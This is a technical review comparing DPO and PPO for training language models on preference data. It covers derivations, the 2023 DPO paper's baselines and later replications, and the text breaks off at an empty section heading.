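# Does DPO Beat PPO? Re-testing the 2023 Result with Stronger PPO Implementations

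## How DPO and PPO learn from preferences, and where implementation choices enter

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers apply them after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and been taught the form of a useful answer through supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Comparisons then teach the model which of several acceptable answers people prefer. People also find comparisons easier to give than scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions on an absolute scale, and had them pick the best of four texts instead.

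Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a general reinforcement learning method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. To use it on preferences, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use PPO to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on comparisons between responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* and reported that, with almost no tuning, it matched or beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of film reviews, summarizing forum posts and answering single questions.

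In 2024, two groups ran PPO with more care, mostly on other tasks, and found that it outperformed DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, reported this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, and Ivison, Wang and colleagues, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Showing that PPO is the better method takes more evidence than showing that the PPO runs behind the 2023 result were poor. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of what each method computes.

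### The goal the two methods share

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the policy: a rule that assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to each response $y$ for a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Both methods begin from the same starting model, the product of supervised fine-tuning (papers call it the SFT model). Both also need a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. If $r(x,y)$ is the quality of a response as a single number, the goal is

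$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

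A learned reward is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that drifts far from the reference model can earn high scores for bad writing. The KL penalty limits this drift and also preserves variety in the output. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

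Nobody observes $r$ directly. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response winning depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation depends on this property.

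A reward model $r_\phi$ learns such scores from preference pairs, each of which holds two responses to one prompt, the preferred $y_w$ and the rejected $y_l$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Developers usually build the reward model from the starting model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The result is far from a perfect judge. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an OpenAI summarization experiment in the open. Their reward models agreed with the human choice on 63% of held-out pairs at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion, on a validation set that deliberately ranged wider than the training data.

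### One PPO step, in order

Text generation selects discrete tokens, so ordinary backpropagation cannot pass gradients through it. PPO instead samples responses from the policy and raises the probability of tokens that led to good results.

Each PPO step starts with the policy generating a response to each prompt in a batch. These responses are the step's on-policy data, and generating them took more than 95% of training time in Ivison and colleagues' runs. The reward model then gives each complete response a single score.

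Next comes the KL penalty, which PPO charges token by token. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases}r_\phi(x,y)&\text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With β at 0.05, a token receives a KL penalty of about 0.035 if the policy gives it probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. In one summary that Huang and colleagues show, the final end-of-text token receives the reward model's score of 4.50, and every other token receives only its small KL term.

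That leaves a problem of credit. A good score at the end of a fifty-token summary does not reveal which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a value model $V$, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is PPO's estimate of how much better things went than the value model expected. The usual recipe, generalized advantage estimation, adds up one-step surprises:

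$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (language-model work generally sets it to 1), and $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the value model's prediction. At $\lambda=0$, the value model's prediction one token later stands in for the rewards after that point. A lower $\lambda$ makes the estimate less noisy, but worse if the predictions are bad.

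The last part is the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. Suppose a token had probability 0.20 at sampling and a positive advantage. Once training has raised it to 0.24, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective goes flat, so this batch gives no reason to raise it further. If the advantage is negative and the probability has risen anyway, the clip does not apply and the gradient pulls it back down. Alongside this, the value model takes a step to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Then the updated policy writes a new batch.

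The clip and the KL penalty restrain different things. The clip limits movement away from the policy of a moment ago, within one batch. The KL penalty limits movement away from the reference model over the whole run. (The appendix of Ivison and colleagues writes the reference model into the denominator of the clipped ratio; in Schulman and colleagues' algorithm the denominator is the policy that did the sampling.)

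PPO needs four models: the policy and the value model, which it trains, and the reference model and the reward model, which stay fixed during this stage (*Investigating on RLHF methodology*, 2024). Because the value model requires memory and computation, researchers have since turned to variants such as GRPO and RLOO that estimate advantages without one, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

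### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and asks whether the sampling loop is necessary. The derivation takes three moves.

The opening move is to solve the objective on paper. Writing the KL term out and dividing by −β turns the maximization into

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(x,y)}\right],\qquad w(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

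If the denominator were a proper probability distribution, this would be a KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. Its values do not sum to one, but dividing by their total $Z(x)$ repairs that without affecting which policy is best:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

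So the ideal policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by its reward. The formula is impractical to compute directly because the partition function $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write.

Now solve the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

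Any optimal policy therefore implies a reward function, which depends on how much the policy changes each response's probability relative to the reference model. The reward expression still contains the intractable $Z(x)$, but this term depends only on the prompt.

The final move puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Two responses to one prompt share the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, the model uses only the difference of their rewards, and the term cancels. Putting the policy under training in the place of $\pi^*$ yields a loss in quantities that any language model can compute:

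$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the reward-model loss again, with the policy's own log-ratios standing in for the scores.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, for one preference pair, training has brought the log-ratio of the preferred response to +2 and that of the rejected response to −1. The policy then assigns the preferred response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response a little over a third. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the loss is −ln σ(0.3) ≈ −ln 0.574 ≈ 0.554. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.201, because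 a larger β turns the same movement away from the reference model into a more confident ranking.

Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would produce the same loss of 0.554, even though both responses have become less likely. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, shows this in a real run of a 1-billion-parameter model, where the margin widens while the probability of the preferred response can drift down. When both responses lose probability, other responses gain it, and the loss function does not control which ones.

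The core of the DPO loss takes four lines of code. DPO training generates no text and uses no reward model or value model. The reference model does not have to stay in memory, since a developer can compute its probabilities for the fixed data once and store them.

### When the two have the same optimum

DPO and PPO derive from the same objective and, under ideal conditions, lead to the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues' proofs assume that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and that the policy can take any form. Equivalence also requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons to determine the relative rewards of all the responses that matter, and training that reaches the minimum in each case.

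Real training meets none of these conditions fully. The pairs cover only a small fraction of the possible responses, and Xu and colleagues prove that with such gaps, some policies that the RLHF objective would rule out minimize the DPO loss. Huang and colleagues also found a practical difference when they trained reward models and DPO models on the same summarization pairs, in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. On held-out pairs, the DPO policy's implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model at all three model sizes, across four random seeds. They suspect this is partly because a reward model can change its score by adjusting one output layer, whereas DPO must shift the probabilities of many tokens. The mathematics therefore cannot settle which method does better. That takes experiments, and their results depend on how well the experimenters ran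 each method.

### What each method leaves to the experimenter

The same study lists its settings for both methods, with β matched on purpose.

| Setting | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 1 pass over 92,858 pairs | 1,000,000 responses, about 8.6 passes over the prompts |
| Optimizer and learning rate | AdamW, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | AdamW, 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine | linear |
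| Batch size | 64 | 512 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Discount γ | – | 1.0 |
| λ for advantage estimation | – | 0.95 |
| Minibatches per batch | – | 1 |
| Passes over each batch | – | 4 |
| Clipping range, policy | – | 0.2 |
| Clipping range, value model | – | 0.2 |
| Weight of the value loss | – | 0.1 |
| Clipping of the value loss | – | on |
| Sampling temperature | – | 0.7 |

PPO also depends on the reward model, which has its own training settings. The table also omits choices made in the code. Huang and colleagues count more than 20 relevant details in their whole pipeline, some of which look too trivial to mention in a paper. Dropout, a routine technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the same token's probability differ between two passes. This corrupts both the KL penalty and the clipped ratio. Using the end-of-text token as padding, which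 is common, can hide that token from fine-tuning, so the model never learns to stop.

Whether a response finishes matters to PPO because the reward model is trained to score a response at its end-of-text token, and a response cut off at the length limit has none. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes frequent truncation as a failure mode in which reward scores become unpredictable. The common fix is to give every unfinished response a fixed low score, such as −1 (Huang and colleagues) or −10 (Ivison and colleagues). Developers also disagree about whether to initialize the value model from the reward model, from the starting model with a fresh output layer, or from a model with no fine-tuning.

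PPO implementations also differ in how they set β, the weight on the KL penalty. Most newer ones hold it fixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they instead adjusted β by up to 2% per step to steer the KL divergence toward a target.

Ivison and colleagues tabulate eight such choices across five PPO implementations, including their own. No two implementations agree on all eight, so a score reported for "PPO" is a score for one particular version of it. The only choice all five share is advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The run settings also differ from those of Huang and colleagues. Ivison and colleagues took a single gradient step on each batch, so the ratio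 $\rho_t$ should have stayed at 1 and the clip, PPO's signature feature, should have had no effect.

DPO has fewer settings to choose than PPO, but they still matter. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates and settled on β = 0.01. DPO appeared in May 2023, but according to Lambert, people didn't find the data and settings that made it work well until about that autumn. DPO mainly saves users from having to tune many interacting settings and generate text each time they test one.

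PPO can also fail in ways that the reward curve doesn't show. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the policy drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs achieved higher penalized reward, the objective PPO maximizes, than the others. But their summaries had degenerated into words strung together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred them to the human-written reference less than 20% of the time.

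All this makes it easy to run PPO badly as a baseline, the established method that a paper compares its new one against. A baseline is under-tuned when its settings or code make it perform well below what it could achieve with the same starting model, data and reward. Xu and colleagues give an example from APPS, a set of programming problems. Their starting model, with 34 billion parameters, solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. After training with plain PPO and a small batch, it solved only 18.0%. The reward came from running the programs against test cases, so a faulty reward model cannot explain the drop. With advantage normalization, a larger batch and a reference model that slowly follows the policy, PPO reached 44.4%.

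Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds on newly sampled responses, scored 34.2% from the same starting model. That is 16 points above the plain PPO run and 10 points below the improved one, so improving PPO reversed the ranking without any change to DPO. This is enough to discredit a comparison with the weaker PPO run, but to judge the two methods fairly, we would also need to know how much effort went into finding DPO's best settings.

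## What the 2023 DPO paper ran and found, and how its PPO baselines were made

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. For sentiment control, they trained the PPO model themselves and tuned its settings. For summarization, the PPO model performed respectably, but they did not describe its training. For dialogue, they downloaded a PPO model published by someone else, couldn't get good answers from it, and replaced it with another method.

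The 2023 DPO paper also tested several simpler methods. Preferred-FT is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, without a reference model. Best-of-N samples N responses from the fine-tuned model, without further training, and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. The dialogue experiment used best-of-N as the stand-in for PPO.

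### Sentiment: a PPO baseline with some work behind it

In the sentiment task, the model was given the opening of a film review from the IMDb dataset and had to continue it in a positive tone. The starting model was GPT-2-large fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. A ready-made sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the preferred continuation in each preference pair was the one the classifier rated more positive. This setup is artificial, but it let the paper measure how much true reward each policy earned.

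The 2023 DPO paper ran three versions of PPO. One learned a reward model from the preference pairs, as PPO normally must. The other two, labelled PPO-GT for "ground truth", received the classifier's score directly. One PPO-GT version used off-the-shelf code, for which the paper cites trlX, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The other used normalized rewards and further tuning of the settings, and the learned-reward version used these improvements too.

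A policy can gain reward by drifting further from its starting point, so the DPO paper plots average reward against KL divergence, which measures that drift. Each method had several training runs. To vary how tightly the policy stayed near its starting point, the PPO runs used target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12, the DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and the unlikelihood runs used four values of that method's own coefficient. The Preferred-FT runs used different random seeds. Each point on the plot shows the average true reward on test prompts and the KL divergence summed over the tokens of a response, measured every 100 training steps. A method's frontier is the upper edge of its points, the most reward it achieved at each level of drift.

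The sweep had 22 runs. The paper gives no breakdown, but four runs for DPO, four for unlikelihood, four for each of the three versions of PPO and two for Preferred-FT would total 22. If that was the split, PPO had three times as many runs as DPO.

DPO's frontier lay above PPO's at every KL value, and also above PPO-GT's. The PPO-GT result is more informative because it rules out a poor reward model as the cause. At any given KL divergence, the policy with the highest average reward is the reweighted reference model from which the DPO derivation starts, with $r$ as the true reward. PPO-GT is trained to reach that policy. Since DPO got a higher reward at the same KL, a better policy existed and PPO-GT did not reach it. DPO also had less information, because its training data recorded which continuation was more positive but not by how much.

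So PPO's shortfall here was a failure of optimization, and it is harder to blame on neglect. The DPO paper normalized rewards, tuned PPO, and sampled 1,024 responses for each PPO step, twice the batch that Huang and colleagues later used for summarization. It doesn't report which settings were searched or how long the search took, so a better configuration may well have existed. Other groups have since rerun the task. Of the paper's three PPO baselines, this is the one with documented attempts to improve it, and it lost by the clearest margin.

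The task is narrow. A model with under a billion parameters continues film reviews, and an automatic classifier's score is the measure of quality. Success on this task is weak evidence of whether either method can train a model to write better summaries or more helpful answers.

### Summarization: 61% against 57%

The summarization experiment used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with summaries written by the people who posted them. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. CarperAI, the research group behind trlX, had already fine-tuned this version on the human-written summaries and published it. The preference pairs came from OpenAI's earlier work on the dataset, in which labellers compared summaries from a different but similarly trained model.

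GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones for the same posts in the test split. The paper reports how often GPT-4 preferred the method's summaries at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities.

At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human ones in about 61% of comparisons and PPO's in about 57%, so this PPO model plainly worked. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-N's. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate fell, in the worst case to that of GPT-J before any fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. Someone who wants the single best summary can avoid most of this problem by setting the temperature to 0, but the drop would matter more in uses that need many different responses to one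 prompt.

The DPO paper also used human judges to check GPT-4's judgments. It compared each of three other models with PPO at temperature 0, PPO's best setting. GPT-4 judged with two prompts. The simple one asked which summary better captured the important information, and the concise one also asked which was more concise.

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | Win rate, humans |
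|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Starting model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1.0 | 199 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

People preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 judgments, and this is the paper's main human evidence for DPO. Judging how strongly a sample of this size supports DPO requires a separate statistical analysis.

GPT-4 favoured PPO over DPO with the simple prompt, but DPO over PPO with the concise one. The main results use the concise prompt because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones, and because GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice was sensible, but it means the 61% and 57% come from the prompt that gave DPO the better result in the direct comparison, and the four-point gap between them is smaller than the seven-point difference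 between prompts.

The agreement rates are also less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for people. On the DPO comparison, two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% of the time with the concise prompt and 70% with the simple one. Yet the simple prompt, which matched individual judgments slightly more often, picked a different overall winner than people did. People and GPT-4 agreed much more often that PPO at temperature 1 was worse than PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 can evidently spot a large difference in quality, but the difference between DPO and PPO was small enough that people disagreed about it a third of the time.

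The middle row bears on the quality of the PPO baseline. People preferred the starting model's summaries 43% of the time, so they preferred PPO's only 57% of the time, a modest gain from a whole stage of reinforcement learning. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) report that human annotators chose their PPO models over starting models of the same size more than 70% of the time on this dataset, at both 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. I would treat this discrepancy as at most a hint that the DPO paper's PPO model was under-tuned, because the two groups used different models, annotators and sampling conditions. Also, with GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO paper's PPO model had a win rate over its starting model of 68% or 73%, depending on the prompt.

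The DPO paper then tested both trained summarizers on CNN/DailyMail news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 compared their output with the dataset's own summaries.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

Both models lost most of their comparisons, as one might expect, since they were trained to summarize personal stories on Reddit. DPO's lead grew to ten points at temperature 0. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence that DPO can generalize about as well as PPO, and noted that PPO had also trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels, which DPO cannot use. The test reused the same two models, though, so if the PPO model was a poor example of PPO, this comparison has the same flaw.

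### Who trained the summarization baseline?

The paper does not make clear whether the authors trained the PPO summarization model themselves with trlX or used one that CarperAI had already trained. It links to CarperAI's fine-tuned starting model but not to the PPO model trained from it. Its appendices list DPO's settings and describe the PPO runs for sentiment, but give no learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient or training length for PPO on summarization.

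CarperAI published a GPT-J PPO model, *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, that could fit the second explanation. Its name matches the starting model's except for the last three letters. It has no model card, the page where developers normally describe how they trained a model. The paper doesn't cite it, and the matching name alone can't establish that the paper used it.

CarperAI's recipe is at least partly public, and it shows what the baseline would have been under this second explanation. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on reproducing OpenAI's summarization work with trlX, takes GPT-J through the usual pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. Raw reward scores vary a great deal between posts, so the code scores the human-written summary of each post as well and subtracts that number:

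$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y_{\text{human}}).$$

A summary with a score of 3.1 on a post whose human summary scores 2.6 thus earns a reward of 0.5.

Earlier notes on the same pipeline, Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, add two details that could affect a comparison. PPO updated only eight layers of GPT-J, which saves memory. The developers also took PPO's prompts from the validation posts, then chose the final model by its average reward on those same posts. Selecting by learned reward is risky because a policy that has begun to exploit the reward model's errors will score higher than one that hasn't. Havrilla and colleagues themselves saw heavy overfitting to the reward model when they trained for too long or set the KL penalty too low, so they stopped runs early.

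Freezing layers seems less worrying. On a sentiment task, the same group could freeze about half of a model's layers before the maximum reward dropped. However, freezing all but two layers hurt performance, more so in larger models.

Even with these documents, nobody could reconstruct the exact settings. Havrilla and colleagues give a KL coefficient of 0.005 for summarization in their main text, while their appendix table lists 0.01 for PPO generally. They say batches of at least 128 are important for stable results, and the table lists 256. They present the table both as a full list of settings for all types of training and as the default unless otherwise noted, so the figures needn't conflict. But the model was published months before their paper, so we can't be confident that it used any of these settings.

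The summarization experiment therefore compared DPO, with little tuning, to one competent PPO model whose tuning is unknown, and DPO did slightly better. This was useful to developers deciding which method to try, but it is weak evidence for ranking the two methods.

### Dialogue: no working PPO model

The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which holds 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each ends with two possible replies, one of which a person had marked as better. The DPO paper tested on conversations with a single exchange. No standard starting model was available for this task, so the paper made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred replies, and then trained it with DPO. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the preferred replies in the test data.

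For PPO, they used a public model from the example code for trlX, which they called a "well-known source". A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reciprocate (2023), had uploaded it as *ppo_hh_pythia-6B* on 20 January, about four months before the DPO paper appeared. Rafailov and colleagues tried various prompts and sampling temperatures, but none made it perform better than the untrained Pythia-2.8B.

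This result is strange enough to suggest a fault in the PPO model or in the prompts it was given. Judging by its name, the model was about twice the size of the one it failed to beat, and it had been trained on dialogue, while the smaller one had not. When Havrilla and colleagues trained PPO models on the helpfulness part of the same dataset, human judges preferred them to fine-tuned models of the same size at least 60% of the time, at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. Their paper doesn't identify reciprocate's upload as one of those models, and the upload may have been trained with different settings. But their results show that PPO could improve a dialogue model with this library and this data.

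The trlX documentation has little more about the downloaded model. Its *Examples* describe a standard run that trains GPT-J on seven GPUs while an eighth hosts the reward model. The published model belongs to the Pythia family, so whoever trained it departed from that run. The model repository's history records only its creation and one upload.

The authors had no usable PPO model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO's performance. They justified this with their summarization results and the fact that both methods optimize the same reward function. DPO matched or beat best-of-128 when each method used its best temperature. DPO was also the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred replies in the dataset.

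Best-of-128 is a strong baseline. It generates 128 answers to each question and keeps one, and generating more gave no further gain in this experiment. DPO reached a similar level with one answer per question, which is impressive. But the comparison cannot show how DPO fares against PPO, because best-of-128 has no policy update, value model, advantage estimate or KL coefficient, and these determine whether PPO succeeds or fails.

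Nor do the two methods have to end up in the same place. Best-of-N can shift the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which for N = 128 is about 3.9. In the sentiment experiment, the same authors let PPO aim for values up to 12. With a good reward model, a PPO policy could move further than best-of-128 and earn more reward. With a poor one, it could move just as far and exploit the reward model's mistakes. The proxy is blind to both possibilities. So of the three tasks in the paper, dialogue gives no direct evidence about PPO at all, apart from the failure of one downloaded model.

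### Why the authors expected PPO to be unstable

Rafailov and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for PPO's difficulties. It concerns actor-critic algorithms such as PPO, in which a value model (the critic) helps train a policy (the actor).

Take the ideal policy $\pi^*$ for a learned reward $r_\phi$ and suppose that training tries to minimize the KL divergence from the current policy to it. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ turns this into

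$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

This is the usual RLHF objective with one extra term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, removing the term doesn't change the best policy but does make training noisier.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, with rewards of 10.2 and 9.8, and β is 0.1. A basic policy gradient weights each sampled response by its reward, so without the extra term it pushes hard to make whichever response it samples more probable. Over many samples these pushes mostly cancel and leave the small difference between them, but chance dominates any single batch. Here $\beta\log Z(x)$ is about 10.13. Subtracting it from each reward leaves weights of +0.07 and −0.33, so the gradient immediately favours the better response and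 discourages the worse one.

Since $Z(x)$ is intractable, PPO needs a substitute. It can either learn a value model, which the DPO paper says may itself be difficult to optimize, or subtract the score of a human-written response, as the trlX summarization code does. The second option amounts to estimating the whole sum from one sample. DPO needs no substitute because $Z(x)$ cancels out.

The mathematics is sound and identifies a real source of noise, but the DPO paper didn't measure how much this noise affects performance in practice. The noise doesn't change the optimum that PPO aims for, and PPO's users can reduce it in several ways, including larger batches and advantage normalization. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect careless PPO to fail, but doesn't show that PPO must fail when implemented carefully.

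### The claim of almost no tuning

The DPO paper reports that DPO did as well as or better than existing methods with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings a developer chooses before training. It says β was not meaningfully tuned for summarization, so those results might underestimate DPO. The summarization experiment did use a different β from the default, and the sentiment frontier used four values, but that sweep traced the trade-off between reward and drift for every method rather than searching for the best DPO run.

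This is well supported as a claim about convenience. A method that beats a respectable alternative on nearly the first attempt is attractive to anyone without the time or hardware for dozens of PPO runs. But the comparison cannot show that DPO wins when both methods are at their best, because DPO was untuned and it is unknown how well the PPO model was tuned.

DPO took time to catch on, which suggests that its convenience had limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the settings that finally worked included surprisingly low learning rates. The DPO paper's default settings evidently needed adjusting for some new models and datasets.

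The paper lists several limits. Its largest model had 6 billion parameters, and it leaves scaling to much larger ones for future work. It calls for a fuller study of how DPO behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and leaves open whether a DPO policy could label its own responses to make use of prompts without preferences. DPO's dialogue performance fell slightly late in training, and the paper raises the possibility that this was over-optimization, which also occurs when PPO exploits a reward model. It also notes that the prompt given to GPT-4 affected the win rates. It doesn't list where its PPO models came from as a limit, though a footnote links to the dialogue model.

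The DPO paper's abstract became more cautious between versions. An earlier version said that DPO improved response quality in summarization and dialogue, and a later one says that DPO "matches or improves" that quality. The claim about sentiment was not softened, because the evidence for it was strongest.

### How developers took up DPO

Rafailov and colleagues presented the DPO paper at NeurIPS 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline, and that most openly released models described as "aligned" had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. DPO was simple enough for these groups to run.

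Two model families, Hugging Face's Zephyr-Beta and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2, strengthened the case for DPO in autumn 2023. Allen Institute researchers would report PPO ahead of DPO the following year. Tülu 2 answered the DPO paper's question about scale by applying the method to a model with 70 billion parameters, as the Interconnects newsletter issue *RLHF progress* announced. Lambert credits the two families with setting off a surge of research on this stage of training.

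Neither project trained a matched PPO model for comparison, so their success showed that DPO worked well enough to build on, but not whether it was better than PPO. Two weeks after the 70-billion-parameter result, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* reported that the debate over the right method had only intensified.

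## Repeating the sentiment and summarization tests with other PPO implementations

In the DPO paper's summarization test, DPO narrowly beat a PPO model with no published training settings. A fairer test needs a documented PPO model trained from the same initial model as the DPO one. Several groups have since trained PPO on Reddit TL;DR, and one has rerun the sentiment task on IMDb reviews. On summarization, PPO matched DPO in one study and beat it by a wide margin in another. On sentiment, nobody appears to have published a well-tuned PPO run that overturns DPO's win.

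### A PPO summarizer with published settings

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 finding that larger models trained with PPO write better TL;DR summaries. They used the openly released Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran four random seeds for each size. OpenAI had searched for good settings separately for fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three stages and did no search, but they took most other settings from OpenAI and so benefited from its earlier work.

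The win rate rose with model size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The reward models may partly explain why two runs at the smallest size degenerated. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better only about 40% of the time, worse than chance, while the larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. The smallest PPO models were therefore maximizing a score that tended to conflict with GPT-3.5's judgments from the start.

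Length explains part of the high win rates. PPO's summaries were generally longer than the starting model's, and GPT-3.5 preferred them more often as they got longer. But when Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the human-written one, PPO beat the starting model in every group. When they rescaled the rewards within each minibatch, the summaries got shorter and the win rate fell, but at equal length PPO did about equally well with and without rescaling.

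### How small details break a PPO run

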